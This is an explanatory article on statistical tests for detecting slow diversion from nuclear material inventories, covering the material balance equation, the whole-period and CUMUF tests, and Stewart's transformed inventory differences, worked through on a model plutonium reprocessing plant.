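# Sequential tests on inventory differences for detecting slow diversion

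## Inventory differences and the problem of a slow loss

Sequential tests on inventory differences are statistical methods for detecting a slow loss from a stock of material. They were developed in nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspection measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. A plant that processes plutonium repeatedly compares its books with its measured stock, and every comparison leaves a small discrepancy. A single discrepancy rarely means much, but a long series may indicate a loss, and the tests provide rules for deciding when it does. Anyone who repeatedly counts a valuable stock faces a similar problem, including people who want to know whether AI accelerators (chips built for training or running AI models) are gradually being diverted from their declared owners.

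### The balance equation

Accounting starts with a boundary. The plant's staff choose an area, measure the material inside it, and from then on measure everything that enters or leaves. The opening inventory plus receipts minus shipments gives the book inventory, which is the amount that ought to be there at the end of the balance period. Then the staff measure what is actually there. The inventory difference is the gap between the two:

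inventory difference = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

The inventory difference is also called "material unaccounted for" (MUF) in nuclear sources. A positive difference is an apparent loss, and a negative one is an apparent gain.

Suppose a plant starts the week with 450.6 kg of plutonium in its tanks and vessels, receives 251.0 kg, and ships 251.0 kg as product and waste. The book inventory at the end of the week is again 450.6 kg. If the measured inventory is 447.9 kg, the inventory difference is 2.7 kg.

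Whether 2.7 kg is alarming depends on what the plant handles. In a store of sealed cans, the difference should be zero, and the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) treats any other value as a sign of a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake, that someone should investigate. Staff have to measure solutions and powders because they can't count them. To determine the plutonium in a tank, they measure the volume, draw a sample, and send it to a laboratory, and each step introduces error.

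Some of the material is also out of reach inside the equipment. Pillay (1989), in *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards*, a Los Alamos course manual, describes the "holdup" that collects in cracks, pores, and poorly circulating stretches of pipe, or reacts with the equipment and clings to it. Staff have to estimate it, often from past cleanouts. In the manual's worked example of a uranium conversion plant, waste carries only 1.2% of the uranium but accounts for about half the variance of the quarterly balance because the plant measures it so poorly. More generally, Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, the documentation for a current accountancy software package, notes that measurement error keeps the balance away from zero even when the plant is running normally.

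### Random and systematic error

Repeated measurements of the same tank under the same conditions scatter around a long-run average, which may itself be a little above or below the true value. In *Inventory Difference Calculations*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Lechner (1981) uses this picture to distinguish random error, the scatter around the average, from systematic error, the gap between the average and the true value. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the random error but not the systematic error.

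The term "systematic error" is used more loosely in practice. Lechner mentions a plant that opens a new bottle of reagent each week. The error from the reagent stays the same for that week and then changes, and safeguards specialists call it a "short-term systematic" error. For a series of inventory differences, the important property of an error is how long it persists. Here, "systematic error" means an error that stays the same between calibrations of the instrument and so repeats in every balance period between them.

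*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence of Balance Periods* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985; Karlsruhe nuclear research center report KfK 3935) compared several tests on a model reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. The plant handles 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year, containing 10 tonnes of plutonium. It works 200 days a year and closes its balance every five working days. In each balance period, about 251 kg of plutonium comes in and the same amount goes out, while some 450 kg is inside the process, close to half of it in the head end, where the fuel first enters.

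The input arrives in 15 batches per balance period, each with 16.73 kg of plutonium. Avenhaus and colleagues give the input measurement a random error of 1% and a systematic error of 1%, each expressed as a standard deviation. For one batch, either error amounts to about 0.167 kg. Over 15 batches the two behave very differently:

- Random errors partly cancel, so their variances add: 15 × 0.167² ≈ 0.42 kg², a standard deviation of 0.65 kg.
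- The systematic error is the same in every batch, so the errors themselves add: 15 × 0.167 ≈ 2.5 kg, a variance of 6.3 kg².

A 1% error therefore produces fifteen times the variance when it repeats from one measurement to the next. The product measurements add little variance because each kind of error is only 0.2%. The waste measurements have errors of 25%, but they also add little because the plant discards only about 1 kg of plutonium per balance period.

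Systematic errors in the inventory measurements cancel in the model. The same instrument measures the opening and closing inventories without recalibration, and the model's inventory stays constant, so an instrument that reads 1% high inflates both by the same amount, and the balance subtracts one from the other. The inventory measurements therefore contribute only random error, with a variance of 4.48 kg² for each inventory. The two inventories contribute 8.95 kg² and the transfers contribute 7.07 kg², for a total of 16.02 kg². The standard deviation of one inventory difference, σ, is therefore 4.0 kg.

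Systematic errors are easy to combine incorrectly. At the fuel fabrication plant that Lechner studied, the staff appeared to net all the quantities of one material type before applying the systematic error, even though those quantities had been measured against different standards. He gives an example with four standards and net quantities of +50, −70, +100, and −70. Each standard has its own independent error, so the correct multiplier for the variance is the sum of the squares, 22,300, whereas netting first gives 10 squared, or 100.

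Diversion is easier to detect in the model than in a real plant in at least one respect. The model has no holdup or unmeasured losses, so measurement error is the only cause of an inventory difference other than diversion.

### Testing one balance

Given σ, the plant's 2.7 kg discrepancy looks unremarkable. A statistical test makes that judgment explicit. It starts from a null hypothesis, here that no material is missing, and sets a threshold that the inventory difference would seldom exceed if the null hypothesis were true. A difference above the threshold raises an alarm.

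The test can signal a loss when there is none, or fail to signal one when material is gone. The probability of the first error is the false alarm probability, and one minus the probability of the second is the detection probability, or power. Lowering the false alarm probability requires raising the threshold, which also lowers the detection probability. Pillay lists four quantities that describe any such procedure: the amount of the loss, the time over which it occurs, the detection probability, and the false alarm probability. Any three of these determine the fourth.

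For a single balance the relation is short. Assume the measurement errors follow a normal distribution. With no loss, the inventory difference has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and it exceeds 1.645σ only 5% of the time, so 1.645σ is the threshold for a 5% false alarm probability. In the model plant that is 6.6 kg. If an amount M is missing, the whole distribution shifts upward by M and keeps its width. The chance of exceeding the threshold becomes

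detection probability = Φ(M/σ − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

To reach 95%, the expression in brackets must equal 1.645, so M must be 3.29σ, or about 13.2 kg. For 50% the bracket must be zero and M is 1.645σ, or 6.6 kg: a loss exactly at the threshold has an even chance of pushing the difference over it. (For the 50% case Avenhaus and colleagues print 1.8 kg. That must be a slip, since by their own formula a loss of 1.8 kg has a detection probability of only about 12%.)

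These figures are best judged against the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg. This amount includes an allowance for losses in conversion and manufacturing, so it is not a critical mass. If 8 kg goes missing from the model plant within one balance period, the test on that period's balance has a 64% chance of detecting the loss. With a false alarm probability of 1%, which the IAEA gives as a typical value, the chance falls to 37%.

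Even a sudden theft of 8 kg is not very easy to detect. An inspectorate might accept a 64% chance of detecting one, particularly since cameras and seals supplement the accounts. Detection is harder when the 8 kg is taken gradually.

### Why successive differences are correlated

Evidence of a slow loss has to be combined from many balance periods, which requires knowing how the errors in those periods are related. The covariance of two inventory differences measures this. It is positive when their errors tend to have the same sign and negative when they tend to have opposite signs. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation.

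The inventory measurement that closes one period also opens the next. If the staff measure that inventory 2 kg too low, the earlier period shows a false loss of 2 kg and the later one a false gain of 2 kg. This lowers the covariance between the inventory differences of neighboring periods by the variance of one inventory measurement, 4.48 kg².

All periods between two calibrations share the systematic errors of the transfer measurements. If the input instrument reads 1% high, the books overstate the plutonium input by about 2.5 kg in every period, and every closing inventory comes up short by that amount. The shared errors add 6.61 kg² to the covariance between the inventory differences of any two such periods, however far apart.

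Distant periods feel only the shared calibration, and their covariance is 6.613 kg². For neighbors the shared inventory takes back most of that and leaves 2.135 kg². The covariance matrix, written Σ, sets all these values out in a table with one row and one column per balance period. For the first four periods of the model plant it reads, in kg²:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
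| Period 1 | 16.02 | 2.135 | 6.613 | 6.613 |
| Period 2 | 2.135 | 16.02 | 2.135 | 6.613 |
| Period 3 | 6.613 | 2.135 | 16.02 | 2.135 |
| Period 4 | 6.613 | 6.613 | 2.135 | 16.02 |

The corresponding correlations are 0.13 for neighboring balances and 0.41 for all other pairs. Two balances a year apart are therefore more strongly correlated than two from successive weeks. This follows from assuming that nobody recalibrates anything during the whole record of 60 periods, a year and a half of operation.

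The pattern is different in Pillay's example of a uranium blending and packaging line, which holds almost nothing when its balance closes each day. Consecutive balances therefore share almost no inventory, and every pair of days has the same covariance, 2.02 kg², against a variance of 6.50 kg². A plant with no systematic error would instead have negative covariances between consecutive balances and zero covariances between all other pairs.

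The covariance matrix rests on assumptions about the instruments, and so does everything computed from it. Staff estimate its entries from calibration records and repeated measurements of known standards. Pillay warns that thresholds calculated as if the variances were known exactly are likely to produce more false alarms than planned. The positive entries far from the diagonal are especially suspect, because an instrument that reads slightly high in every period produces much the same pattern of inventory differences as a thief who takes a little in every period.

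### Staying below every threshold

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, the removal of a significant quantity in a single action, from protracted diversion, a series of small removals that add up to a significant quantity over a balance period. Its balance period runs from one full physical inventory to the next, commonly six months or a year, because a thorough inventory usually requires stopping the plant and draining or flushing the process lines. With balances every five days, an abrupt loss is instead defined as one concentrated in one or a few balance periods, and a protracted loss as one spread in small amounts over many. The loss pattern is the list of amounts lost in each period.

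Frequent balances were introduced because annual ones reveal losses late and measure them imprecisely. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for closing a balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant is 1%. On a throughput of 10 tonnes, that is a standard deviation of 100 kg, or about a dozen significant quantities. Near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator estimates the in-process inventory while the plant keeps running, allows a balance every week or so with a standard deviation of 4 kg. This makes an abrupt loss much easier to detect.

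Testing each period's inventory difference separately is a weak defence against slow diversion. Someone who removes 1 kg per balance period shifts each difference by a quarter of a standard deviation, which raises the chance of an alarm in any given period from 5% to 8%. After eight periods, about two months, they have taken 8 kg, a significant quantity. At 0.2 kg per period, taking the same amount requires 40 periods, a working year, and the chance of an alarm in each period is 5.5%, which an inspector could not distinguish from the 5% false alarm rate.

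The inspector also could not keep the threshold at 6.6 kg in practice. Forty tests a year at 5% each produce two false alarms a year on average, and each one sets off an investigation. To hold the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5%, the inspector would have to raise the threshold to roughly 12 kg. That figure treats the periods as independent. Positive correlation makes at least one false alarm somewhat less likely, so the figure is cautious. At the higher threshold, an abrupt loss of 8 kg has only about a 15% chance of being detected in the period when it happens. A diverter who takes 1 kg every period removes 40 kg over the year, or five significant quantities, and the chance that any balance that year exceeds the threshold is at most 11%.

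In these calculations, the diverter does not falsify the records and relies on measurement error to hide the missing material, which appears in the inventory difference. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF." A diverter can also falsify the records so that the balance closes. No test on the operator's own figures will detect this, so inspectors have to find it by measuring the material themselves. Avenhaus and colleagues assume throughout that the operator's data are genuine.

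### High detection probability against early detection

To detect a protracted loss, an inspector can analyze the inventory differences from many periods together. Forty differences that each slightly suggest a loss can together be strong evidence of one, even if none is remarkable alone. The best way to combine them depends on the inspector's goals, and two reasonable goals conflict.

Tests for slow diversion have two competing aims. One is a high detection probability by the end of the record, which favors waiting because a decision based on all the data can use more evidence than an earlier one. The other is early detection, which is urgent for plutonium. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium oxide or nitrate, the forms in which a reprocessing plant handles its purified product, into finished metal weapon components takes one to three weeks. Even a correct alarm at the end of the year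 would come too late to be useful. Early detection therefore requires a test after every balance, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Limiting the overall false alarm probability requires higher thresholds, which lower the detection probability.

Avenhaus and colleagues point out that the two aims, detecting a loss at all and detecting it quickly, need different measures. Detection probability makes sense for a record with a fixed end. Speed is measured by average run length, the expected number of periods until a test signals. Calculating it assumes a series that goes on forever, in which most tests will eventually raise a false alarm. Statistical theory provides a best test for detection probability over a fixed record, but they knew of no equivalent result for speed. A safeguards authority also cannot let its series run indefinitely, because it has to state at regular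 intervals whether material is missing. After comparing the candidate tests, Avenhaus and colleagues found none that was best in all circumstances and left the choice to governments and safeguards authorities.

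## Adding up the whole record: the best guarantee and its delay

An inspector who knew in advance how a diverter would spread a loss over the balance periods would also know which test to use. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that when both hypotheses are fully specified, one test has the highest detection probability for a given false alarm probability. To apply this test, the inspector divides the likelihood of the observed data with the loss by their likelihood without it, and raises an alarm if the ratio is large enough.

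### The best test for a known loss pattern

Write the inventory differences from n periods as a column of numbers, x, and the loss pattern as another column, m, whose entries add up to the total loss M. With normally distributed errors, the ratio rises and falls with a single number:

m′Σ⁻¹x

Here Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and the prime turns the column m into a row. The result is a weighted sum of the inventory differences. In *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, a report from the Karlsruhe nuclear research center, Avenhaus (1982) derives the power of the test. With a false alarm probability of 5%, it is

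detection probability = Φ(√(m′Σ⁻¹m) − 1.645)

When the errors in different periods are independent, each period's weight is its expected loss divided by the variance of its inventory difference, so periods with a large expected loss and precise measurements count most. When the errors are correlated, the inspector can also use one period to correct another. Suppose the model reprocessing plant runs for two periods, and the inspector knows that any loss will occur in the second. The best statistic is then the second difference minus 0.13 times the first, because a high first difference suggests that the input instrument reads high, which would inflate the second difference too. If the plant had no systematic error, the inspector would instead add 0.48 times the first difference, because an error in the shared inventory measurement raises one difference and lowers the other.

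With this test, the inspector has a 65% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg (one significant quantity) in the second period. But if the diverter takes the 8 kg in the first period, the loss lowers the test statistic, and the chance of an alarm drops to 3%, below the false alarm probability. The Neyman-Pearson test requires the loss pattern, which only the diverter knows, so an inspector can't use it directly.

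One approach is to guess the pattern of loss. In 1978 the statistician John Jaech worked out the best weights for a loss of the same size in every period, which are proportional to Σ⁻¹e, where e is a column of ones. He also required the weighted sum to be an unbiased estimate of the total loss. Avenhaus reports Stewart and Wincek's objection that these weights suit a constant loss, such as a leak, but are of doubtful value against someone who chooses the pattern deliberately. Avenhaus adds that unbiasedness matters to an operator who wants to estimate losses, but not to an inspector who wants to detect diversion.

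Frick (1979) allowed the amount lost to vary from period to period and looked for the weights that would make diversion easiest to detect. No weighted sum he tested was more sensitive than the traditional balance over the whole record.

### The pattern that is hardest to detect

Frick's result covered only weighted sums. In 1981, Avenhaus and Jaech, in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, extended it to every possible test. The proof, which Avenhaus sets out in full, begins with the diverter. Suppose that whatever pattern the diverter picks, the inspector somehow replies with the best test for it. The diverter then wants the pattern for which even the best test has the lowest power, which means making m′Σ⁻¹m as small as possible while the entries of m still add up to M. The solution is

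worst pattern = M × Σe / (e′Σe)

Multiplying the covariance matrix Σ by the column of ones adds up each row. The denominator, e′Σe, is the sum of all the entries in Σ, which is the variance of the sum of all the inventory differences.

The next step is to find the inspector's best reply to this pattern. When the worst pattern is substituted into m′Σ⁻¹x, the matrix Σ and its inverse cancel, leaving the plain sum of the inventory differences multiplied by a constant. Every intermediate inventory appears in this sum twice, once as a closing inventory with a minus sign and once as an opening inventory with a plus sign, so it drops out. What remains is the first inventory plus all net transfers minus the last inventory. The inspector would have calculated the same number if nobody had taken stock in between. This is the whole-period test, and its detection probability is

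guaranteed detection probability = Φ(M/√(e′Σe) − 1.645)

Any loss pattern with total M raises the sum by exactly M and leaves its variance unchanged, so the diverter can't lower the whole-period test's detection probability by changing the pattern. The inspector can't do better by changing the test either, because the sum is already the best test against the worst pattern. Game theorists call such a pair of choices a saddle point. No other test with the same false alarm probability can guarantee a higher detection probability against an unknown pattern.

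In the formula for the worst pattern, the row sum for a period is the covariance between that period's inventory difference and the total. If nothing were missing and measurement errors alone pushed the total up to M, the record would on average match the worst pattern exactly. A diverter who follows this pattern is imitating measurement error, so once the inspector knows the total, the shape of the record provides no further evidence of diversion.

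In the model plant, where nobody recalibrates for 60 periods, the imitation is almost even, with about 1% more taken in the first and last periods than in the others. If the staff recalibrated the transfer instruments after every period, the diverter would take 63% more in the first and last periods than in each of the rest. Those two periods contain the opening and closing inventory errors of the whole record, which no neighboring period cancels, so the diverter can hide more material in those periods. Even then, if the loss is constant, using Jaech's weights for a constant loss instead of the plain sum reduces the smallest loss that an inspector can detect with a given probability by only 0.3% over 60 periods.

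The case of two periods is short enough to work through. Each inventory difference has a variance of 16.02 kg², and the covariance is 2.135 kg². The variance of the sum is

2 × 16.02 + 2 × 2.135 = 36.3 kg²

and its standard deviation is 6.03 kg. The two row sums are equal, so the worst pattern is half the loss in each period. The inspector raises an alarm if the sum exceeds 1.645 × 6.03, or 9.9 kg. For a 95% detection probability, the total loss must be 3.3 standard deviations, which is about 19.9 kg. A single balance required 13.2 kg. The diverter can therefore take more in total over two periods than in one, but only about 9.9 kg in each, because the errors partly cancel in the sum.

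The guarantee is weaker for smaller amounts. The whole-period test has a 38% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg over the two periods, while an inspector who knows that the loss will fall in the second period has a 65% chance. Over 60 periods without recalibration, accumulating systematic errors raise the standard deviation of the sum to 154 kg.

### Premises of the result

Avenhaus presents the problem as a game between the inspector and a plant operator who may divert material. The inspector loses something by raising a false alarm or detecting a diversion, and loses more by missing a diversion than by detecting it. The operator gains from an undetected diversion and loses from a detected one or from a false alarm. Nobody can put credible numbers on these payoffs, and critics had objected to game theory in safeguards for that reason. Avenhaus shows that the numbers aren't needed at this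 stage, because once the false alarm probability is fixed, the two sides compete only over the detection probability.

That simplification assumes that both players make their choices at the start. The operator fixes the whole loss pattern and doesn't adjust it as inventories come in, while the inspector chooses a test and reaches a verdict only at the end. Avenhaus calls this delay in the verdict the most important assumption in this part of his analysis, because it makes detecting a loss in the first week worth no more than detecting it in the last. If early detection is worth more, the payoffs no longer drop out, and the best thresholds depend on how much the inspector values each week of earlier detection.

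The total loss and the length of the record are also fixed. The inspector doesn't need to know the total, because the worst pattern has the same proportions for any amount and the test is always the plain sum. The length matters more, because a diverter who takes a fixed amount every week with no planned end has no total to spread. Avenhaus asks how one would describe the diversion of a finite quantity over an infinite horizon.

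Finally, the theorem assumes that the diverter knows the test and the covariance matrix. This assumption is cautious, but it has a drawback if the real diverter is careless, because the plain sum's detection probability stays the same even if the whole loss occurs in a single week. Avenhaus writes that any departure from the worst pattern would raise the detection probability, but that is true only if the inspector learns of the departure and changes the test.

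### Whether more frequent balances help

The theorem implies that when the diverter chooses the pattern, an inspector with 60 inventory differences can guarantee no better chance of detection than an inspector with a single balance over the same period. This was awkward for a field that was investing in frequent inventories, which had seemed the natural remedy for imprecise annual balances. Smith, Stirpe and Shipley (1980), for instance, described near-real-time accounting systems for future plants with large throughputs.

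Other calculations led to similar conclusions. Avenhaus describes unpublished work in which Shipley used a different statistic that also treated the true inventories and transfers as unknown. In a numerical study of two periods, Shipley too found it better to leave out the middle inventory. Avenhaus and Hans Frick had examined a procedure that removes the correlation between periods and then tests each period separately. Their calculations indicated that its guaranteed detection probability falls as the number of inventories per year rises.

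The separate tests cause that fall, because each one uses up part of the permitted false alarm probability. The extra inventories don't, since an inspector can always ignore them and keep the original guarantee. Frequent inventories can also be less precise than annual ones. The *Near Real Time Material Accountancy Technical Status Report* (1983) notes that the plutonium in a reprocessing plant's solvent extraction system doesn't appear to be directly measurable, which could make an analysis of successive balances less sensitive. This problem affects the plain sum only through its first and last inventories, which the staff can take after flushing out the plant.

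The main argument for frequent balances is that they can reveal a loss sooner, and Avenhaus concludes that this is the only purpose of additional inventories, though they also help investigators work out when a loss began. In his calculations for the separate tests, however, adding inventories doesn't steadily shorten the expected detection time, counting only the cases in which the inspector detects the loss. He also quotes an official statement from 1981 that IAEA safeguards never give timeliness "equal importance in comparison to detection sensitivity". On that ranking, the whole-period test is a reasonable first choice despite its delay.

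Another argument is that the worst case may not be the likely one. If an inspector had grounds to expect an abrupt loss, frequent balances would help a great deal, because they confine the loss to a period with a small measurement error. Even then, the best test is hard to find unless the inspector also knows which period to watch. Avenhaus couldn't analytically derive the optimal strategy for a diverter who takes everything in one randomly chosen period, even when there were only two periods. Simulations did not support the obvious guess that the diverter should choose each period with a probability proportional to its share in the slow worst pattern.

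### Checking the running total every period

The CUMUF test (for "cumulative MUF") is a compromise between the guarantee and speed. After each balance, the inspector adds the new inventory difference to the running total and compares the total with that period's threshold. If the total is higher, the inspector raises an alarm. Otherwise the test continues, and the inspector can conclude that nothing is missing only after the last period. Statisticians call such a test sequential, because it allows a decision after every observation, and truncated, because it has a fixed last period.

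Choosing the thresholds to maximize the guarantee would remove all the early checks. No test has a higher guarantee than the plain sum, and the CUMUF test becomes the plain sum if the inspector sets every threshold before the last one infinitely high. To keep the early checks, Avenhaus and colleagues give every check the same false alarm probability when considered alone. Each threshold is then the same multiple of the standard deviation of the running total at that point. The running totals are strongly correlated, since each contains all the earlier ones, so the overall false alarm probability has no simple formula. Instead, the inspector simulates many records without a loss and adjusts the multiple until the desired share of them, such as 5%, triggers an alarm.

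The worst pattern for this test is a loss that occurs entirely in the last period. An earlier loss raises every later running total, so the inspector has several chances to detect it, but a loss in the last period raises only the final total, which has to exceed a higher threshold than in the whole-period test. An inspector can calculate the detection probability for this case and use it as a lower limit for every other pattern. The running total is also an unbiased estimate of the amount lost so far, which is useful after an alarm.

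For two periods in the model plant, each check has a false alarm probability of 3.2%. The first threshold is 7.4 kg and the second 11.2 kg, compared with a single threshold of 9.9 kg for the whole-period test. Against a loss of 19.9 kg, the detection probabilities are:

| | Half in each period | All in the second period |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-period test | 95% | 95% |
| CUMUF test | 93.6% | 92.6% |

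The early check lowers the guarantee by 2.4 percentage points, but if the diverter splits the loss evenly, it gives the inspector a 74% chance of detecting the loss after the first period, when half the material is still in the plant. This trade-off is good over two periods but gets worse in longer records, where more checks have to share the false alarm probability. A long run of low differences can also pull the total down so far that a loss beginning late goes undetected for some time.

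A more recent method gives up less of the final power. In *Anytime Validity is Free*, Koning and van Meer (2025) start from any test with a fixed end. After each observation, they calculate the probability that this test will eventually reject the null hypothesis, given the data so far and assuming that the null hypothesis is true. Monitoring this probability throughout the record doesn't raise the false alarm probability, and at the end it agrees with the original test. The usual approach, building a sequential test from the start, can lose a lot of power. In their example with 100 observations, the conventional test has a power of 91%, while a standard sequential test reaches 79%, even when it uses the true effect size.

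Suppose the diverter at the model plant is taking 19.9 kg in two equal parts, and the first inventory difference equals its expected value, 9.9 kg. Even if the second period were free of loss, the sum would have a 63% chance of ending above the threshold. With this method, the inspector would know after the first week that an alarm was likely but not certain.

Acting on that probability early can raise the false alarm probability. Koning and van Meer describe an older rule, stochastic curtailment, which stops as soon as the probability passes a chosen level, such as 90%. The false alarm probability is then at most that of the original test divided by 0.9. To stay within 5%, the inspector would run the final test at 4.5%, which reduces the guarantee for 19.9 kg only from 95% to 94.6%. But the first inventory difference would have to exceed 13.5 kg to stop the record, and an evenly split loss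 has only a 19% chance of producing such a difference. The rule retains more of the guarantee than the CUMUF test but gives much less early warning.

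## Stewart's transformed inventory differences

The running total carries every old measurement error forward, so late in the year, a loss that began last week must be detected against the accumulated errors of forty balance periods. An inspector looking for recent losses would do better with a separate number for each period, provided that number also uses the earlier record to reduce the noise. K. B. Stewart, who worked at the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State, found such a number in the 1950s while working on a bookkeeping question.

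### Which inventory opens the next period

When a balance closes without an alarm, the plant has two figures for the same stock: the book inventory and the measured inventory. At Hanford the staff opened the next month with the measured figure and dropped the other. Stewart compared this to a laboratory that analyzes duplicate samples, uses both to check its precision, and then estimates the average from only one. If nothing is missing, both figures estimate the true inventory, and a weighted average of the two can be more precise than either:

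starting inventory = c × book inventory + (1 − c) × measured inventory

If the errors in the two figures are independent, the variance of this average is c² times the variance of the book inventory plus (1 − c)² times the variance of the measured inventory. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best weight:

c = var(measured) / (var(book) + var(measured))

The less precise figure always gets some weight, but less than the other. In one of Stewart's examples, the book inventory is 75, the measured inventory is 78, and the book figure has 1.5 times the variance of the measured one. The weights are therefore 2/5 and 3/5, and the opening inventory for the next month is 76.8, with a variance 40% lower than that of the measured inventory.

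Suppose for now that the model reprocessing plant has only random errors. A measured inventory has a variance of 4.48 kg². The book inventory after one period has a variance of 4.93 kg², because it contains the error of the opening inventory and a small error from the transfers. The weight c is therefore 0.48. In the earlier example, the book inventory at the end of the week was 450.6 kg and the measured inventory was 447.9 kg, so the second week would open at 449.2 kg.

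This starting inventory is the measured inventory plus c times the gap between the two figures, and the gap is the first inventory difference. Closing the second balance with it gives a transformed inventory difference, which many nuclear sources write as MUFR:

MUFR(2) = MUF(2) + c(2) × MUF(1)

The same step works after every balance. The inspector computes a new book inventory from the weighted starting figure, averages it with the new measurement, and carries the result forward:

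MUFR(i) = MUF(i) + c(i) × MUFR(i−1)

The weight c(i) is the variance of the inventory measurement between the two periods divided by the variance of MUFR(i−1). In the model plant, it rises from 0.48 to 0.61, then to 0.67, and settles at 0.73.

### Why the new series is uncorrelated

The first inventory difference is the book inventory minus the measured inventory, and the second transformed difference contains both figures with weights c and 1 − c. Their covariance is therefore

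c × var(book) − (1 − c) × var(measured)

This is zero at the weight that minimizes the variance of the starting inventory. If the gap between book and measurement helped to predict the error in the starting inventory, the inspector could use the gap to reduce that error, and the variance would not be at its minimum. The same argument applies to later periods, so every transformed difference is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. If the errors are normally distributed, the differences are also independent.

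The proof requires errors in different periods to be independent, except for the error in the inventory that neighboring periods share. Stewart wanted a precise inventory estimate, and Avenhaus and colleagues note that the uncorrelated series was a by-product.

They date the idea to 1958 and cite an article in volume 12 of the journal *Technometrics*, which can't be right. Beebe (2024), in a bibliography of the journal, gives February 1959 for its first issue and May 1970 for Stewart's article, "A New Weighted Average". Stewart had presented the method at a meeting in May 1959, and his paper appeared that November in the proceedings, the US Atomic Energy Commission's *AEC and Contractor SS Materials Management Meeting*. An earlier version may explain the 1958 date. The Hanford report *B-PID and Inventory Estimates with Minimum Variance* covers the same problem for one month and for any number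 of months, but its catalogue record has no author or date. ("B-PID" was Hanford's term for the inventory difference, with the opposite sign.)

### How a constant loss builds up

If a diverter takes an amount m in every period, the first inventory difference has an expected value of m. The book inventory is then too high by m, and the weighted starting inventory is too high by 0.48m. The second balance includes that excess plus the second period's loss, so its transformed difference has an expected value of 1.48m. The third transformed difference has an expected value of 1.91m.

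Stewart's 1959 paper gives the limit of this growth. After many periods the expected value approaches m/t, where t is the weight of the measured inventory, or 1 − c. If r is the variance of one period's transfers divided by the variance of one inventory measurement, then

t = (√((r + 2)² − 4) − r) / 2

When the two variances are equal, t is 0.618. Stewart's example of this case covers four months, which provide five estimates of the final inventory: the last measurement, and each of the four earlier inventories updated with all later transfers. The best weights, from newest to oldest, are 34/55, 13/55, 5/55, 2/55 and 1/55. The combined estimate has 38% less variance than the last measurement alone.

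In the model plant with random errors only, the transfers are much more precise than the inventories. Here r is 0.10 and t is 0.27, so a constant loss eventually appears in the transformed difference at 3.67 times its size, while the standard deviation falls from 3.1 kg to 2.5 kg. A loss of 1 kg per period shifts an ordinary inventory difference by a third of a standard deviation, but it eventually shifts the transformed one by about 1.5 standard deviations.

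### Errors that persist between periods

Real plants don't recalibrate their instruments every week, and the favorable result above depends on errors that start afresh each period. When transfer errors carry over from one period to the next, Avenhaus and colleagues point out, the starting inventory with the least variance no longer produces an uncorrelated series. They therefore drop the starting inventory and look directly for weights that remove the correlation. Each transformed difference is the current inventory difference plus a weighted sum of all the earlier ones:

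MUFR(i) = MUF(i) + a(i,1) × MUF(1) + … + a(i,i−1) × MUF(i−1)

Every pair of transformed differences must have zero covariance, which gives n(n − 1)/2 equations for the same number of unknown weights, or 1,770 for 60 periods. Statisticians call this step diagonalizing the covariance matrix, because the transformed series has a covariance matrix with zeros off the diagonal.

For the second period the condition gives

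a(2,1) = −cov(MUF(1), MUF(2)) / var(MUF(1))

With random errors only, the covariance is −4.48 kg² and the variance is 9.41 kg², which gives Stewart's weight of 0.48. With the plant's systematic errors, the covariance is +2.135 kg² and the variance is 16.02 kg², which gives a weight of −0.13. Both weights already appeared in the best test for a loss known to fall in the second period. The negative weight corrects for calibration error, but it also removes part of a constant loss m, so the second transformed value has an expected value of only 0.87m.

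The third transformed difference is MUF(3) − 0.08 × MUF(2) − 0.40 × MUF(1). The older balance gets the larger weight because it is more strongly correlated with the third. The expected value is down to 0.52m. The table follows a loss of 1 kg per period through the model plant, with all values in kilograms:

| Period | Random errors only: expected value | Standard deviation | With systematic errors: expected value | Standard deviation |
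|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.07 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 2.70 | 0.87 | 3.97 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 2.58 | 0.52 | 3.63 |
| 5 | 2.60 | 2.51 | 0.20 | 3.13 |
| 10 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 0.06 | 2.72 |
| 40 | 3.67 | 2.48 | 0.01 | 2.52 |

When systematic errors persist, an ongoing loss that began in the first period almost disappears from the transformed series within ten weeks, because the inspector has no earlier record to distinguish it from a calibration error.

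The transformed difference's standard deviation falls over time, which makes a sudden loss easier for the inspector to detect. After 40 periods without a loss, the inspector can estimate the calibration error fairly precisely from the record, and the transformed difference has a standard deviation of 2.5 kg, compared with 4.0 kg for the ordinary one. If 8 kg then disappears in a single week, a test of that week's transformed value with a 5% false alarm probability has a 94% chance of detecting the loss, compared with 64% for the same test on the ordinary difference.

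### Other routes to the same series

D. J. Pike, A. J. Woods and D. M. Rose, in a 1980 report from the University of Reading, described the transformation in terms of conditional expectations. They predicted each inventory difference from all the previous ones and subtracted the prediction:

MUFR(i) = MUF(i) − E(MUF(i) | MUF(1), …, MUF(i−1))

The remainder is the forecast error. If the measurement errors are normally distributed, the best forecast is a weighted sum of the earlier differences, with the same weights as in the diagonalization but with opposite signs. No other weighted sum of the earlier differences gives a forecast error with a smaller variance. Neither Stewart's derivation nor the diagonalization requires normality, but without it the transformed values may be uncorrelated but not independent.

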